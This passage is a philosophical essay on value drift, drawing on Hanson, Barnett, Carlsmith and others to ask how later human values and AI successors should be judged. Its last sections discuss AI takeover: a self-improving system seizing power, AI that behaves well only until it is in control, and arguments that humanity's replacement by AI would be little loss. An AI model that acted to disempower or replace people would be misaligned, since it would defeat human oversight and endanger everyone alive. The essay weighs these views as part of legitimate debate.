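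The pushes add up to 394 and the pulls to 141, a ratio of 2.8 to 1. Part of the gap comes from Hanson listing more pushes than pulls. The average push scores 39 and the average pull 24, a ratio of about 1.7 to 1. If the ranking is right, people mostly lost confidence in what they had inherited and had much weaker reasons for adopting one replacement over another, which would leave a lot of room for drift.

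Most of the causes on the list would pass a process standard. Fashion is the only one that is plainly status-copying, and it has 8% of the total weight. The share rises to 24% if we add adaptiveness, on the ground that people copied successful countries without knowing which of their values had helped. Atheism has the most weight, but whether it passes depends on whether the supernatural beliefs were false. Atheists and believers will therefore disagree about whether people corrected a mistake or lost vital information. Rationality is also less reassuring than it sounds, since people can become more confident in their reasoning without reasoning any better.

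Hanson's polls are weak evidence about history because the people who answer them are neither historians nor a random sample of the public. Hanson says polling historians would have been better, but he couldn't afford it. He also asked six language models to rank the causes. Their rankings differed a good deal from the poll results, especially for the pushes, and they are not independent of one another because the models learned from much the same writing.

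The result also depends on the list, since neither exercise could have revealed the importance of a cause that Hanson had left out. In *Many Culture Causes*, he tried again with sixteen different causes, including elite youth culture and a return to laziness and selfishness. This time he asked three language models to list fifty cultural changes in each of two periods, 1700–1900 and 1900–2025, and to score every cause against every change. He discarded the answers of a fourth model, Grok, because its round totals suggested that it had never produced the detailed scores.

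### What ended slavery

The abolition of slavery is a hard test for a standard that judges changes in values by how they came about, because nearly everyone today approves of the result and historians disagree about the causes.

Some of the causes were good. Abolitionists handed out drawings of the conditions on ships carrying slaves across the Atlantic. Accurate drawings would have persuaded nobody if the voyage had been comfortable. Argument also mattered. In 1780 an enslaved woman in Massachusetts named Bett, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard someone read the new state constitution, which declared that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom on that ground and won. As Cofnas notes, the court was probably receptive because the state already had a strong abolitionist movement.

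Other causes are mixed. Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* informed readers about the abuse of slaves, but it also won sympathy by falsely portraying them as childishly helpless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Progress*, Anthony Appiah argues that many people in Britain already thought the slave trade immoral, and that a concern for honour finally moved them to end it. A wish to look honourable would be a poor reason for believing that slavery is wrong, but it is less of a problem if it only makes people act on what they already believe.

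Economic change is the hardest to classify. Hopster draws on Nigel Pleasants, who argues that the campaign against slavery could succeed only once wage labour offered a workable alternative. Hermann (2019), in *The dynamics of moral progress*, likewise holds that changes in social, economic and epistemic conditions drive moral progress more than individual insight does. People may have condemned slavery only when it was no longer profitable. But an affordable alternative may also have helped them judge slavery more honestly, because people who profit from a practice have a motive to excuse it. The same economic change could have had both effects, even on one merchant.

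In the American South, abolition came by force. Lincoln freed most of the slaves in a proclamation meant to help win the Civil War, in which about 700,000 combatants died. The proclamation would have weakened the Confederacy whether or not slavery was wrong. Buchanan and Powell contrast this with abolition in the British Empire, which they say came without bloodshed. They think progress by cleaner means is better, and that people may one day refuse to call a change moral progress unless its means were clean. The contrast is too sharp, because several hundred enslaved people died in the Jamaican rebellion of 1831 and the executions that followed, and the rebellion helped persuade Parliament to end slavery.

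Abolition does fairly well on the test in Massachusetts and badly in South Carolina, yet it was no less of an improvement in South Carolina. One problem is that the test considers how the change came about but not what had kept the old value in place. Slaveholders had maintained slavery by violence for generations. Many Southern states made it a crime to teach slaves to read, and slaves had no say in the laws that governed them. If coercion counts against a value, it counts more heavily against the defence of slavery than against abolition. A fair test of any change, including one during a delay, has to compare the causes of the new values with those of the old.

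### Who chose the good causes?

Judging later values by how they came about requires a list of good and bad causes of moral change, and someone has to decide that argument belongs among the good ones and obedience among the bad. Around 1140 the abbot Bernard of Clairvaux pursued the philosopher Peter Abelard for heresy, complaining that Abelard relied on human reason where faith was needed. Bernard would have listed scripture and obedience to the Church as good causes and a taste for argument as a bad one. If our list only reflects our own intellectual habits, then this standard is also circular, because it indirectly judges later values by our own.

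Philosophers have tried to avoid this by describing a fair procedure. Philip Kitcher, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, would have a disputed practice judged in an ideal conversation among everyone it affects, all fully informed and sympathetic to one another. The procedure doesn't assume that any particular answer is right, but it does assume that everyone affected should have a say, which a Spartan slaveholder would have rejected. Theories that start from agreed examples of progress have the same problem. Sauer and colleagues report the objection that such theories take the present order for granted and may even reinforce it.

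Some items on the list are easier to defend than others. Bernard would have objected to a forged letter from the Pope as strongly as Abelard would. People of almost every outlook rely on accurate information and honest witnesses when they buy land or choose a doctor, so they have some reason to want the same when their values change. Equal voice for everyone and distrust of tradition are more controversial. We can therefore run the test twice, once with only the widely shared items and once with the full list. Bernard and Abelard can agree that a change fails if a government lied about the facts, but failing a change only because people deferred to their elders reflects our own values, so we have to argue for that verdict.

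### When a good process ends badly

Even with an agreed list, good causes only make improvement more likely. Suppose each change produced by a good process independently has a 70% chance of improving values and a 30% chance of making them worse. After ten changes, there is an 85% chance that most were improvements, but also a 97% chance that at least one made values worse, and we can't tell from the test which changes did.

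Hanson thinks that something like this has happened on a large scale. In his account, people saw reasoning succeed in technology and business, gave it too much credit, and then trusted it to redesign their values. He argues that technology and business had improved because people could try many versions and copy the ones that worked. If a thousand villages each have their own marriage customs, a bad custom ruins one village and the others can learn from it. If those villages merge into one nation with a thousand firms, people can still compare a thousand ways of keeping books, but they have only one set of marriage customs. On this view, people could have argued honestly at every step and still have ended up with values that do badly by Hanson's preferred standard, adaptiveness, meaning how well a culture's values help it survive and spread.

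The argument needs more evidence than a set of polls, and it assumes that the values worth having are those that help a culture spread. But its point about experiments doesn't depend on that assumption, because whatever we want from marriage customs, we learn more by comparing several than by living under one. Buchanan and Powell recommend something similar for different reasons. They worry that cautious reform will leave unnoticed injustices in place, and want society to listen to its disadvantaged members and tolerate bold "experiments of living". A long delay would give such experiments time to show results, provided people were still free to live differently from their neighbours.

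## Judging later values by their results

Anyone who wants to learn from experiments in living has to decide what counts as a good result. If a village adopts a new marriage custom and then has fewer quarrels but also fewer children, whether the custom has worked depends on which matters more. Three measures might settle such questions without relying on anyone's present values: how well a culture survives and spreads, how well it solves its members' problems, and how much its members suffer.

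### Why Hanson thinks cultures have stopped improving

Hanson prefers to judge values by how adaptive they are. In *Our Big Oops* (2025), he credits human success to natural selection acting on what people copy from each other. Copying works best when results are easy to see. Someone who wants more fish can copy the bait of whoever catches the most. It is much harder to tell which attitudes to marriage or work help a society last, so people copy successful people wholesale and punish neighbours who break shared norms. Hanson argues in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* that such norms improve only when whole cultures compete, with some dying out and others taking their place.

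This requires many separate cultures, a fair number of which die out, and norms that change slowly enough for selection to keep up. In Hanson's account, the world met these conditions three hundred years ago. It had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and war, famine or disease soon destroyed any that went badly wrong. Nation-states then absorbed the peasant cultures, and national elites came to share a single outlook. Wealth, health and peace now keep nearly every culture alive. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, which keeps changing the conditions that norms have to suit. Activists also win prestige by changing norms for reasons that have little to do with survival.

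A hypothetical example shows why selection matters so much here. Suppose each of a thousand villages changes its customs at random once per generation. One change in three raises a village's ability to survive by one point, and the other two lower it by one point. Without selection, the villages lose a third of a point per generation on average. Now suppose that after the first round of changes the worse half of the villages die out, and people from the better half settle their land. Two-thirds of the surviving villages have improved, so the average is a third of a point higher than at the start, but only because half the villages died out. If the thousand villages merge into one, there are no longer competing villages to select among, and the expected loss of a third of a point returns.

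Hanson considers whether reason could replace selection. If people changed their norms because they had worked out which ones were useful, fast change in one large culture might be safe. He doubts that people change norms this way, because he thinks they mostly use reason to justify norms they adopted in other ways.

In *Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift*, an interview on The Jim Rutt Show podcast, Hanson defines drift as change that comes neither from selection nor from a programme that selection favoured long ago, such as an inherited tendency to behave differently when crowded or rich. This is narrower than value drift, which can have any cause. Drift in Hanson's sense can also have a direction. He suspects that people are returning to the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel, democracy and promiscuity, and less war, self-control, work, religion and fertility. Most people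 who worry about moral decline would not expect this list to include peace and democracy.

In the same interview, Hanson uses companies as a small-scale model of civilisations. Their cultures change quickly and usually for the worse, he says, although managers can dismiss almost anyone and stand to make a fortune by preventing the decline. Most innovation in industry comes from good companies replacing bad ones. The leaders of civilisations have weaker powers and weaker incentives, so we should expect them to do no better. The comparison is useful but exaggerates decay. A company that has lasted ten years was probably unusually good or lucky at the start, and many such companies would get worse afterwards even if their cultures were as likely to improve as to deteriorate.

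### Doubts about the mechanism

Hanson's main example is falling fertility. *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* (2026) calls it the "clearest example" of a maladaptive trend, because healthy species don't shrink in times of peace and plenty. Hanson gives two explanations. Old habits may produce bad results in new conditions. For instance, people still pursue status, but status now takes years of education in a city, which compete with having children. Cultural evolution may also have become too weak to correct such errors or keep out new ones.

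To estimate how much cultural evolution has weakened, he asked five language models how much faster people would correct these misfirings if it were as healthy as it used to be. The median answer was about 5.5 times, so a correction that once took 50 years would now take about 275. This is the least convincing part of his case, because the question assumed that cultural evolution had weakened and the models had no record of past corrections to measure.

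A commenter on *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* thinks fertility is a poor example, because economic changes explain most of the fall. Women can earn more, children contribute less to a household, and fewer children die. Japan's birth rate did not drop merely because the Japanese copied the West. The commenter also expects selection to act most strongly on fertility in the long run, since the children of people who ignore a norm of small families will make up a growing share of each generation.

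Hanson partly agrees with this last point. The Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) have been doubling in number about every twenty years, and if that continued they would dominate the world in a few centuries. A little over 400,000 Amish live in North America, so at that rate they would number eight billion in about 285 years. But the time depends heavily on how many leave. If an extra fifth of the population left every twenty years, reaching eight billion would take about 420 years, and if an extra half left, the group would stop growing. In a discussion of Hanson's theory, one participant expects a growing Amish population to produce liberal offshoots, which would then become the majority.

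Mises Wire, which publishes economics in the tradition of Ludwig von Mises, rejects Hanson's theory, arguing that it treats men and women as merely physical and so can't explain why couples make different choices about children. This objection doesn't apply, because the theory is about ideas that people copy from each other, and selection requires couples to differ.

Hanson also expects innovation to halt within about 50 to 100 years as the population shrinks. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay by someone who interviewed him and largely accepts his diagnosis, finds this the weakest step in his argument. The economist Charles Jones, whose models Hanson relies on, wrote that his results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading scholars of cultural evolution, think universities and laboratories have made progress depend less on population size. Boyd would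 worry more if there were only 100,000 people. Hanson answers that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics. He accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going but doubts that it will arrive in time, a doubt that is hard to share given recent progress in AI.

### Survival of what, and for whom?

In the forum post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a puzzled listener could not see from whose point of view drift was a problem. If Hanson is right about the mechanism and the Amish replace today's liberal culture, selection has worked exactly as it should. Yet Hanson fears losing innovation, liberty and the "precious things we are creating", as someone inside the liberal culture would.

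Hanson replied that we value things about our culture that its replacement would discard. Romans who liked Roman culture should likewise have wanted to prevent its fall and replacement by a Christian one. He talks about an outside view only to make people notice the threat. A participant objected that this was still not an outside view, because valuing those things is part of belonging to the culture. Hanson had also argued that the fall of a culture as global as ours would do widespread damage, which outsiders could regret too.

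His reply makes adaptiveness a means to other ends. He makes the same argument in *Our Big Oops*, where he says that since "maladaptive lineages go away", anyone who wants their descendants to achieve something needs to have descendants. That is true, but what someone wants their descendants to achieve depends on what that person already values, and can't be derived from adaptiveness.

Adaptiveness is not a circular standard, however, since Hanson thinks his own culture fails it badly. The judge's values enter earlier, when the judge decides that lasting matters and chooses what has to last. It might be a religion, a set of institutions, a family line or the human species, and the same change can help one and destroy another. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, had several thousand members in the 1840s and now have about three. Judged by adaptiveness, their values failed badly. A Shaker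 would have said that they lived as God wished, and we can't tell whether they did from the number of members.

A practice can also spread because it is vicious. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), quotes the philosopher Dale Jamieson's observation that a society might pass on more of its members' genes because rape is common there, which nobody would call moral progress.

### How winning values can still be a loss

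Competition can also leave everyone worse off without any vice. Guive Assadi, whose research Garfinkel supervised, develops Garfinkel's point that nobody chose farming more fully in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*. Assadi writes that farmers got more food from each piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. If Stone Age people could have voted on the change, most would probably have rejected it.

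Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad, but competition can shape what people care about as well as how they live. Assadi imagines settlers spreading through space, where anyone who uses resources for something other than further expansion gradually falls behind. Suppose two groups start out equal in size. One puts everything into expansion and grows by 2% a year, while the other uses a tenth of its resources for music and grows by 1.8%. After 1,000 years the first group outnumbers the second by about seven to one, and after 3,000 years by about 360 to one. While there is room for both, the musicians still have more music every year. Once there is no room left to expand, they have to defend their share or give up the music.

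In the most extreme case, which Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, competition among digital minds might eliminate consciousness because it doesn't help them work. The governance researcher Allan Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" for the danger that competition could permanently remove most of the future's worth. Assadi leaves open how likely or how bad this would be. The argument assumes only that competitiveness and moral desirability are different properties, so selection for one may reduce the other.

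Hanson and Assadi agree that selection on cultures is weak now. Hanson fears that it will stay weak, while Assadi fears that it will grow strong again. Assadi argues that this may happen because incomes can't rise forever on limited resources, and because if technology stops changing, competition will have time to eliminate whatever doesn't help a culture survive. A world government might prevent strong selection from returning, but it could also become a tyranny with no rivals to learn from. For someone judging a delay, this means that the people of 2070 could have values that are less adaptive than ours but better, or more adaptive but worse.

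### Solving the problems a society has

If moral progress works like technological progress, it needs neither a final goal nor a moral truth. Sauer points out that wheels have improved enormously since prehistory by working better, without becoming any truer. If morality also has a function, we can ask whether a later generation's values serve it better than earlier values did.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks morality's original function was to prevent "altruism failures". Early humans depended on each other, but their concern for each other was limited, and the resulting quarrels were slow and painful to settle. Norms that made people share food or keep promises reduced these quarrels. Peter Railton adds a mechanism that keeps this process going. When a society ignores a group's interests, the group organises and causes unrest, and order returns once the society meets the group's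 demands.

Buchanan and Powell object that this can't explain concern for those who neither cooperate nor rebel, such as infants, severely disabled people and animals. Sauer answers by combining the two theories: people love their own relatives enough to organise on their behalf. This works for disabled people whose families campaign for them, but not for battery hens, which have no human relatives. The philosopher Catherine Wilson notes that rigid social roles can also hold a society together, so values might serve that function well by confining people to those roles.

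Amanda Roth has a broader version, in which a problem is any trouble or conflict among people's beliefs, values and experience of living. People solving a problem may revise their goals as well as their methods. She distrusts theories that aim at a perfect society, because people can excuse almost any cruelty as a step towards it, and because nobody knows what it would look like. Sauer also rejects a fixed end point. He borrows a comparison of moral norms to headlights, which light only a short stretch of road but are enough for the whole journey.

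Sauer doubts that Roth's account picks out the right changes. Some ancient law held that if a man raped your daughter, you could rape his. Punishing the rapist instead was clearly progress, but it is hard to name the problem it solved, other than that the old rule was wrong. A change can also solve a problem without being progress, as when a government ends teenage pregnancy by sterilising every teenager. Roth replies that a real solution must not create worse problems, and that what counts as a solution depends on background values. This excludes the sterilisation, but only because we already know it would be worse.

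People's values also determine whether they see a problem. In 1851 the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright proposed that slaves who ran away had a disease, which he named drapetomania. Slaveholders saw the escapes as a problem, while the runaways' problem was with the slaveholders. A judge who asks what problems this society had must therefore decide whose problems to count. A problem can also end because people stop minding it. Complaints about a leaking church roof will stop if the parish repairs it, but also if everyone stops going to church.

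Even so, the problem-solving standard is less biased than judging later values by how far they are from our own, because the judge has to find out what troubles other people. We can limit its remaining bias by counting only problems that both generations recognise, and by asking people at the bottom of society as well as those at the top. If people in 2070 still want to prevent war, and their values make them better at it, we can call that an improvement without sharing the rest of their outlook. We would need a separate argument to count their new problems or the ones they have stopped noticing.

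### Suffering, early death and violence

Almost every morality treats pain, the death of children and violence as bad, at least when nothing else is at stake. So a judge could ask whether later values reduce these harms. This measure can rank another generation above the judge's own. For most of history, about half of all children died before they grew up, while today fewer than one in twenty-five dies before the age of five.

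The psychologist Steven Pinker has made the best-known case for progress in these terms. PsyPost's *Implacable optimism*, a profile of Pinker, accepts the basic finding that a person's chance of a violent death was far lower in 2014 than in 1014. It quotes the philosopher John Gray's complaint that Pinker ignores how many Enlightenment thinkers were illiberal or favoured political violence. That complaint is relevant to who deserves credit for the decline in violence, but not to whether the decline happened.

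To judge a generation's values by its results, though, we have to know whether the values caused those results, since penicillin saved the children of cruel parents as well as kind ones. To find out, we have to compare people with different values and similar means, or ask what the earlier generation would have done with the later one's medicine.

Judging values by their results also requires deciding how much each result matters. If people in 2070 suffer less, live longer and kill each other less often than we do, their values have probably served them well whatever weight we give to each result. If they live longer but in more pain, the verdict depends on how we weigh longer life against pain. It also depends on whose pain we count. People now kill more than eighty billion land animals a year for food, so counting chickens as well as humans may change our verdict on the last century from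 triumph to catastrophe.

Measuring welfare also leaves out some things people value. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion agrees that an early death is bad, but thinks disobeying God is worse. The society in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* would do well on a count of suffering and violence, but its people have lost art, family and any wish for freedom. People who prize holiness or liberty above comfort can accept every number in such a count and still say that values have declined. In practice, welfare works better as a warning sign of decline than as a complete standard, because people of nearly every outlook could recognise the loss if later values brought back torture or let children die of preventable disease.

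### Falling fertility by each standard

People alive today can examine falling fertility for themselves. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports that births worldwide have probably fallen below the number needed to replace the population for the first time. In *The Luxury of Children* (2026), the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde dates this drop to 2025 and expects the world's population to peak around 2055, decades earlier than the United Nations projects. Several rich countries have stayed below 1.5 children per woman for years. At 1.5, each generation is about 71% of the size of the one before, so births fall by roughly three-quarters in four generations.

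Researchers disagree about how much of the fall in fertility reflects a change in values. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, argue that adults in rich countries now give parenthood a lower priority, as norms about work, gender, parenting and leisure have changed and people have found more to do with their lives. Fernández-Villaverde puts more weight on costs. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (2026), he argues that fertility has fallen because modern life makes childlessness cheap and a third child more expensive. If he is right, many people may want children as much as their grandparents did but have fewer because of the cost, and there would be little value drift to judge.

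If Kearney and Levine are right and priorities have changed, though, the culture that most of the world's elites share does badly by the standard of adaptiveness, while the Amish do well. A commenter on *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* asked why Hanson wasn't celebrating, since humanity is in no danger of extinction and fertile groups are outcompeting the rest. If adaptiveness were the only standard, it is hard to see why he shouldn't celebrate. He is worried because he cares about what the less fertile groups would lose.

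Smaller families have freed many women from unwanted pregnancies, but they have also left fewer workers to support each pensioner. In *Revisiting Hansonian Fertility Policy* (2026), Yair Halberstadt treats the shortage of workers as a public finance problem and suggests that governments sell companies a share of each newborn's future income tax and give the parents the money. If the scheme worked, it would solve the problem without people coming to value children more.

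The accepted view of the population problem has also reversed within a lifetime. Reason's *Forget the population bomb. The new fear is a population implosion* (2026) contrasts today's fear of depopulation with the last century's panic about overpopulation. In the 1970s, officials in India sterilised about six million men in a single year, many under pressure, to bring the birth rate down. Anyone who judged values then by whether they solved society's problems would have welcomed a fall in fertility.

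Another problem is more personal and closer to what Roth has in mind. A thirty-year-old reader of Hanson's list of misfirings wrote that it perfectly matched their own reasons for not having children, then added, "And I do want kids." A society where many people feel this way has a problem by its members' own standards, even if it can fund its pensions.

Having fewer children has mostly improved welfare so far. Fewer women die in childbirth, and parents can spend more on each child. Later effects could be bad if old people lack care or medical research slows. But the largest disagreement is about people who will never exist. Suppose a world of eight billion people with an average welfare of 7 out of 10 shrinks to four billion with an average of 8. Total welfare falls from 56 billion to 32 billion. Someone who thinks each additional happy life makes the world better will consider this a great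 loss, while someone who cares only about how well people's lives go once they exist will consider it a gain.

| Standard | Verdict on falling fertility | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptiveness | Bad for the dominant world culture, good for the Amish and Haredim | Which culture has to last |
| Problem-solving | Good for women who wanted fewer children, bad for those who pay for pensions | Whose problems count |
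| Welfare | Mostly good so far, uncertain later | Whether lives that never begin are a loss |

Timing is also a problem for anyone who opposes delay because they see low fertility as a sign of worsening values. The people in charge now already belong to the culture that brought births below replacement, so locking in today's values would preserve the fault. A delay would give selection time to correct it, but would have to last for centuries if Hanson's figure of 275 years is roughly right.

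## Applying the same standard to future humans and to AI successors

Even if AI is not delayed, today's people might not control the future, because the AI that arrives sooner could have its own values. AI successors are systems that would take over from humans much of the power to shape the future. Many supporters of delay fear the values of such systems, while some opponents fear the values of later humans. Either fear could be right, but either could also be presentist bias. Later humans and AI successors would both differ from us, so anyone who counts difference as loss should condemn both, but people tend to count it only against the successors they already dislike.

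### Strangers with or without AI

When ChatGPT was new and many people wanted a pause in AI development, Hanson argued that most fear of AI is really fear of the future. The argument has three premises. First, humans can adopt very different cultures. Second, cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at rates that roughly tracked technological and economic change. Third, such change will probably become more than fifty times faster within about a century. If all three are true, our descendants will soon have values very unlike ours, even if nobody builds advanced AI.

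The random-walk model gives a rough idea of how different future people's values would be from ours. Suppose a generation lasts 25 years and moves values one unit in a random direction. After fifty years, values will typically be about 1.4 units from ours. If values changed fifty times faster, the same fifty years would bring a hundred generations' worth of change, and the typical distance would be 10 units. Many of us would still be alive to meet these people, and Hanson expects them to be more powerful than us and to come into conflict with us.

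In Hanson's view, this is close to the most dramatic fear about AI, in which a single system suddenly improves itself, takes over with changed values and kills everyone. The remaining differences are that the descendants are machines, that the change is faster, and that one dominant AI is less likely than a world of competing parties to respect the property of obsolete humans. Hanson doubts it matters much that the descendants are machines.

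The third premise is less plausible if AI is delayed, so the very strange descendants in Hanson's argument would mostly live in a world that had not delayed it. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a 2026 forum post against pausing AI, predicts that AI able to replace human labour will raise economic growth at least tenfold and eventually drive most innovation. If culture changes at the pace of the economy, delaying that AI would slow value drift too. A commenter on the post expects growth comfortably above 5% a year even if AI stopped improving in 2027, which is perhaps double the recent rate. Doubling the rate of change would raise the distance after fifty years only from 1.4 to 2. Hanson also fears that innovation will halt as populations shrink, which would make a fiftyfold speed-up less likely.

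### Does the case against AI prove too much?

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) used the same point against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In Hanson's paraphrase, they argue that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind is little help in predicting what it will want in new circumstances. For example, it would have been very hard to predict that natural selection would give humans a taste for calorie-free sweeteners or sex with contraception. They conclude that we can't predict what an AI will want once it is far more powerful than we are, and that most of the things it could want would lead it to kill us. Joyful minds are also rare among possible minds, they add, so the AI probably wouldn't enjoy the world it had taken over.

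Hanson objected that this reasoning applies to any descendants who change. If "us" is the small group of creatures we belong to, and "them" is the much larger group that selection or training has altered, the argument implies that they will kill us and live without joy, even if they are human. Some people answered that AI could change faster, or that human desires are less easy to change. Hanson replied that culture also changes people quickly and makes them very easy to change, and that he saw no reason to care about clock time, since what matters is how much the creatures involved experience.

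The objection works against anyone who says that we can learn nothing about a mind from its origins. It doesn't defeat the more modest claim that we have much more evidence about what human upbringing produces than about what AI training produces. Human upbringing has produced thousands of generations, in every sort of society, and most of those people loved somebody and minded being hurt. We have only a few years' experience of training capable AI systems.

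People disagree about how much we can predict from training. A commenter on Hanson's piece argued that even odd human tastes were predictable, because evolution gave animals rough detectors for useful things such as sugar, and anything new that resembles sugar will trigger them. Another commenter replied that this doesn't explain poetry, chess or monasticism. A third quoted Maarten Boudry's comparison with dogs, which are mostly meek because breeders decide which dogs reproduce. AI companies likewise choose which systems to develop and release, and they want friendly ones. That is encouraging while humans do the choosing, but AI successors would have taken over much of that power.

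### Barnett's charge of species preference

Barnett argued in 2025 that the standard case for delaying AI treats it like an asteroid. A large enough asteroid could permanently end all civilisation on Earth. The loss would be enormous, since Nick Bostrom has estimated that a spacefaring civilisation could eventually support far more than 10²³ human lives. But AI systems that killed or disempowered humanity would still exist and could build a civilisation. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the eight billion people alive, but it would not eliminate everything that might have followed.

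A utilitarian who gives equal weight to the welfare of all sentient beings has no reason to prefer human lives as such. Barnett concludes that people who make the standard case mostly rely on an unstated preference for the human species. They seem to value the species above the individuals in it, as a nationalist might value the nation above its citizens. Barnett suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments to see whether they still sound impartial.

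Barnett compares replacement by AI to the replacement of one generation by the next, and coins the word "shumanity" for everyone alive today. In little more than a century, shumanity and its members' particular values will be gone. We don't regard this as the end of all value, because other people will carry on. If AI replaced us, one group would again die out while another continued civilisation, so Barnett doubts that this would be much worse.

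Barnett also asks us to compare two futures. In one, everyone alive enjoys another hundred years in utopia and dies painlessly, and then sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and a new set of humans replaces them. Barnett suspects that most people would choose the first, even though humanity goes extinct. They probably would, but the futures differ in both what happens to the living and who replaces them. To test how much people care about the species, we would have to give the living the same hundred good years in both. I expect many people would then choose the humans, and the dispute would be about whether they had a good reason.

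One critic said Barnett was shifting the burden of proof, since the claim that an AI civilisation would be worth as much as ours is a strong one. Barnett replied that it might be worth far more or far less, so we should suspend judgement. But someone who suspends judgement can't also assume that little would be lost.

*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* extends the comparison to hunter-gatherers. Farming threatened everything that mattered to them, and war, slavery and displacement did wipe out whole cultures. Yet the world continued, and the post's author is glad that earlier people accepted the trade. As with the Greeks, this gladness doesn't prove that the trade was good, and the hunter-gatherers who lost their land had good reason to resist it.

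### Genes, upbringing and training

The most common reply to both Hanson and Barnett is that human descendants will be much more like us than AI will. Babies inherit brains that learn in particular ways, and they feel pain and want company, so people with very different childhoods still enjoy music and a good meal. A language model learns from human writing without any of these inborn traits. One critic agrees that it would be terrible if the next generation cared about almost nothing we care about, but thinks this is very unlikely for humans and quite likely for AI.

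Barnett answers that the comparison should be with the AI systems companies will actually build, which they will shape with human data and their own training methods. Hanson goes further in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, arguing that culture has shaped human behaviour more than DNA has for at least ten thousand years. He says we are now giving AI systems our laughter, friendship, art, law and liberty, so they are literally our descendants. He compares stopping them from existing to forbidding anyone to leave Earth because people in space would eventually outnumber those who stayed.

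The analogy assumes too much, since the first people to leave Earth would have human bodies and human parents. Hanson adds that natural selection favours instincts that make us support our descendants, however strange they are. Like adaptiveness, this matters only to someone who already cares about leaving descendants of that kind. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from AI fitting into the human economy to AI sharing human values. An AI's good behaviour while it works for humans doesn't show what it would do if it were in control.

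AI values would probably be further from ours than our grandchildren's will be. That alone doesn't make them worse, so a critic has to name something valuable that humans are likely to pass on and AI is likely to lack. One critic proposed empathy and the capacity for pleasure and pain, which help to explain why some people care about everyone's welfare. The reply was that humans also have intuitions that get in the way of welfare, such as the wish to preserve wild habitats even where the animals suffer, and that AI might not share these. The critic answered that AI might just as easily lack the helpful intuitions. This is a better argument than one about distance because both sides are discussing a standard that later humans could also fail.

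### A future that nobody experiences

AI successors might have no experiences. They could fill the galaxy with factories and research institutes and nobody would enjoy any of it, which Bostrom called "a Disneyland without children". Such a future would be worthless to anyone who thinks value depends on experience. Barnett considers this objection confused, arguing that it assumes without justification that biological brains have a special quality that computers can't reproduce.

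Opinion on AI consciousness is divided. Ford (2026), in *What should AI be to us?*, reports that the Associated Press now tells journalists that AI systems don't think or feel, and that Pope Leo XIV has denied that they feel joy or pain. Ford also describes research suggesting that language models can have something like access consciousness, the ability to get at a thought and use it, which is different from feeling anything.

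Someone unsure whether AI successors would have experiences could still expect much welfare from them. Suppose there is a 70% chance that they have experiences, and that if they do, they get one and a half times as much welfare as humans from the same resources. Their expected welfare is then 0.7 × 1.5, or 1.05 times ours. But there is also a 30% chance that replacing us leaves nothing of value, and many people would refuse that gamble for an expected gain of 5%.

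Hanson answers that humans run this risk too. In *AI is Acceleration*, he says we know very little about which physical systems are conscious, so people who keep altering their brains and bodies might one day stop being conscious without anyone noticing. It is fair to apply the same standard to both humans and AI, but that doesn't make the risks equal. A person born in 2070 will almost certainly have a brain like ours, which is the best evidence of experience we have, while an AI system will lack that evidence however well it talks.

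### What happens to the people alive now

AI successors might kill everyone, which children don't do in ordinary generational replacement. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) states the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's view that, if researchers built superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, the expected outcome would be human extinction. This objection to AI successors doesn't depend on their values being further from ours. We would object equally to grandchildren who killed us, even if they agreed with us about everything else.

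Barnett accepts that the deaths of eight billion people would be an absolute disaster, but wants to weigh that risk against the lives AI could save. In one exchange he considered a ten-year pause that would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. About 68 million people would die each year during the pause, or 680 million in total, 8.3% of the world's population. If AI medicine would have saved them all, and only people alive today count, the pause would lose far more lives than it could be expected to save. His critic agreed that, on those assumptions, a pause must reduce the risk by roughly one percentage point a year to be worthwhile, but expected a larger reduction.

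Barnett thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that waiting would do little to help, because planes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer through wide use. Learning this way only works if people survive the accidents. A commenter agreed that people learn by using a technology, but pointed out that it is harder to adapt when change is very quick.

Hanson replies by again comparing AI with humans. Anyone who fears only AI must believe that human descendants would spare us even if a decade brought as much cultural change as a thousand years does now. Hanson asks how sure they are of that. At today's pace of change, we can be fairly sure our descendants will spare us, because our grandchildren will know us, many will be fond of us, and the rest can just wait for us to die.

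Another critic objects to AI successors because of what we owe to future people. On this view, earlier generations left us institutions and wealth on the understanding that we would pass them on, and we have no right to trade away our grandchildren's share of influence. This is a preference for humans, but it has a reason behind it, and that reason doesn't depend on AI values being worse. The critic admits that the objection weakens with time, since we owe much less to people in the very distant future.

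### If both would be worthless

Hanson and Barnett sometimes seem to argue that, because human values will drift anyway, we should worry less about AI. Carlsmith draws the opposite conclusion, that if later humans might make a worthless world, we have reason to take more care over the future, whoever runs it. A second danger doesn't make the first less serious. Carlsmith adds that we can take this care without fixing today's opinions in place, by leaving room for changes we would endorse on reflection.

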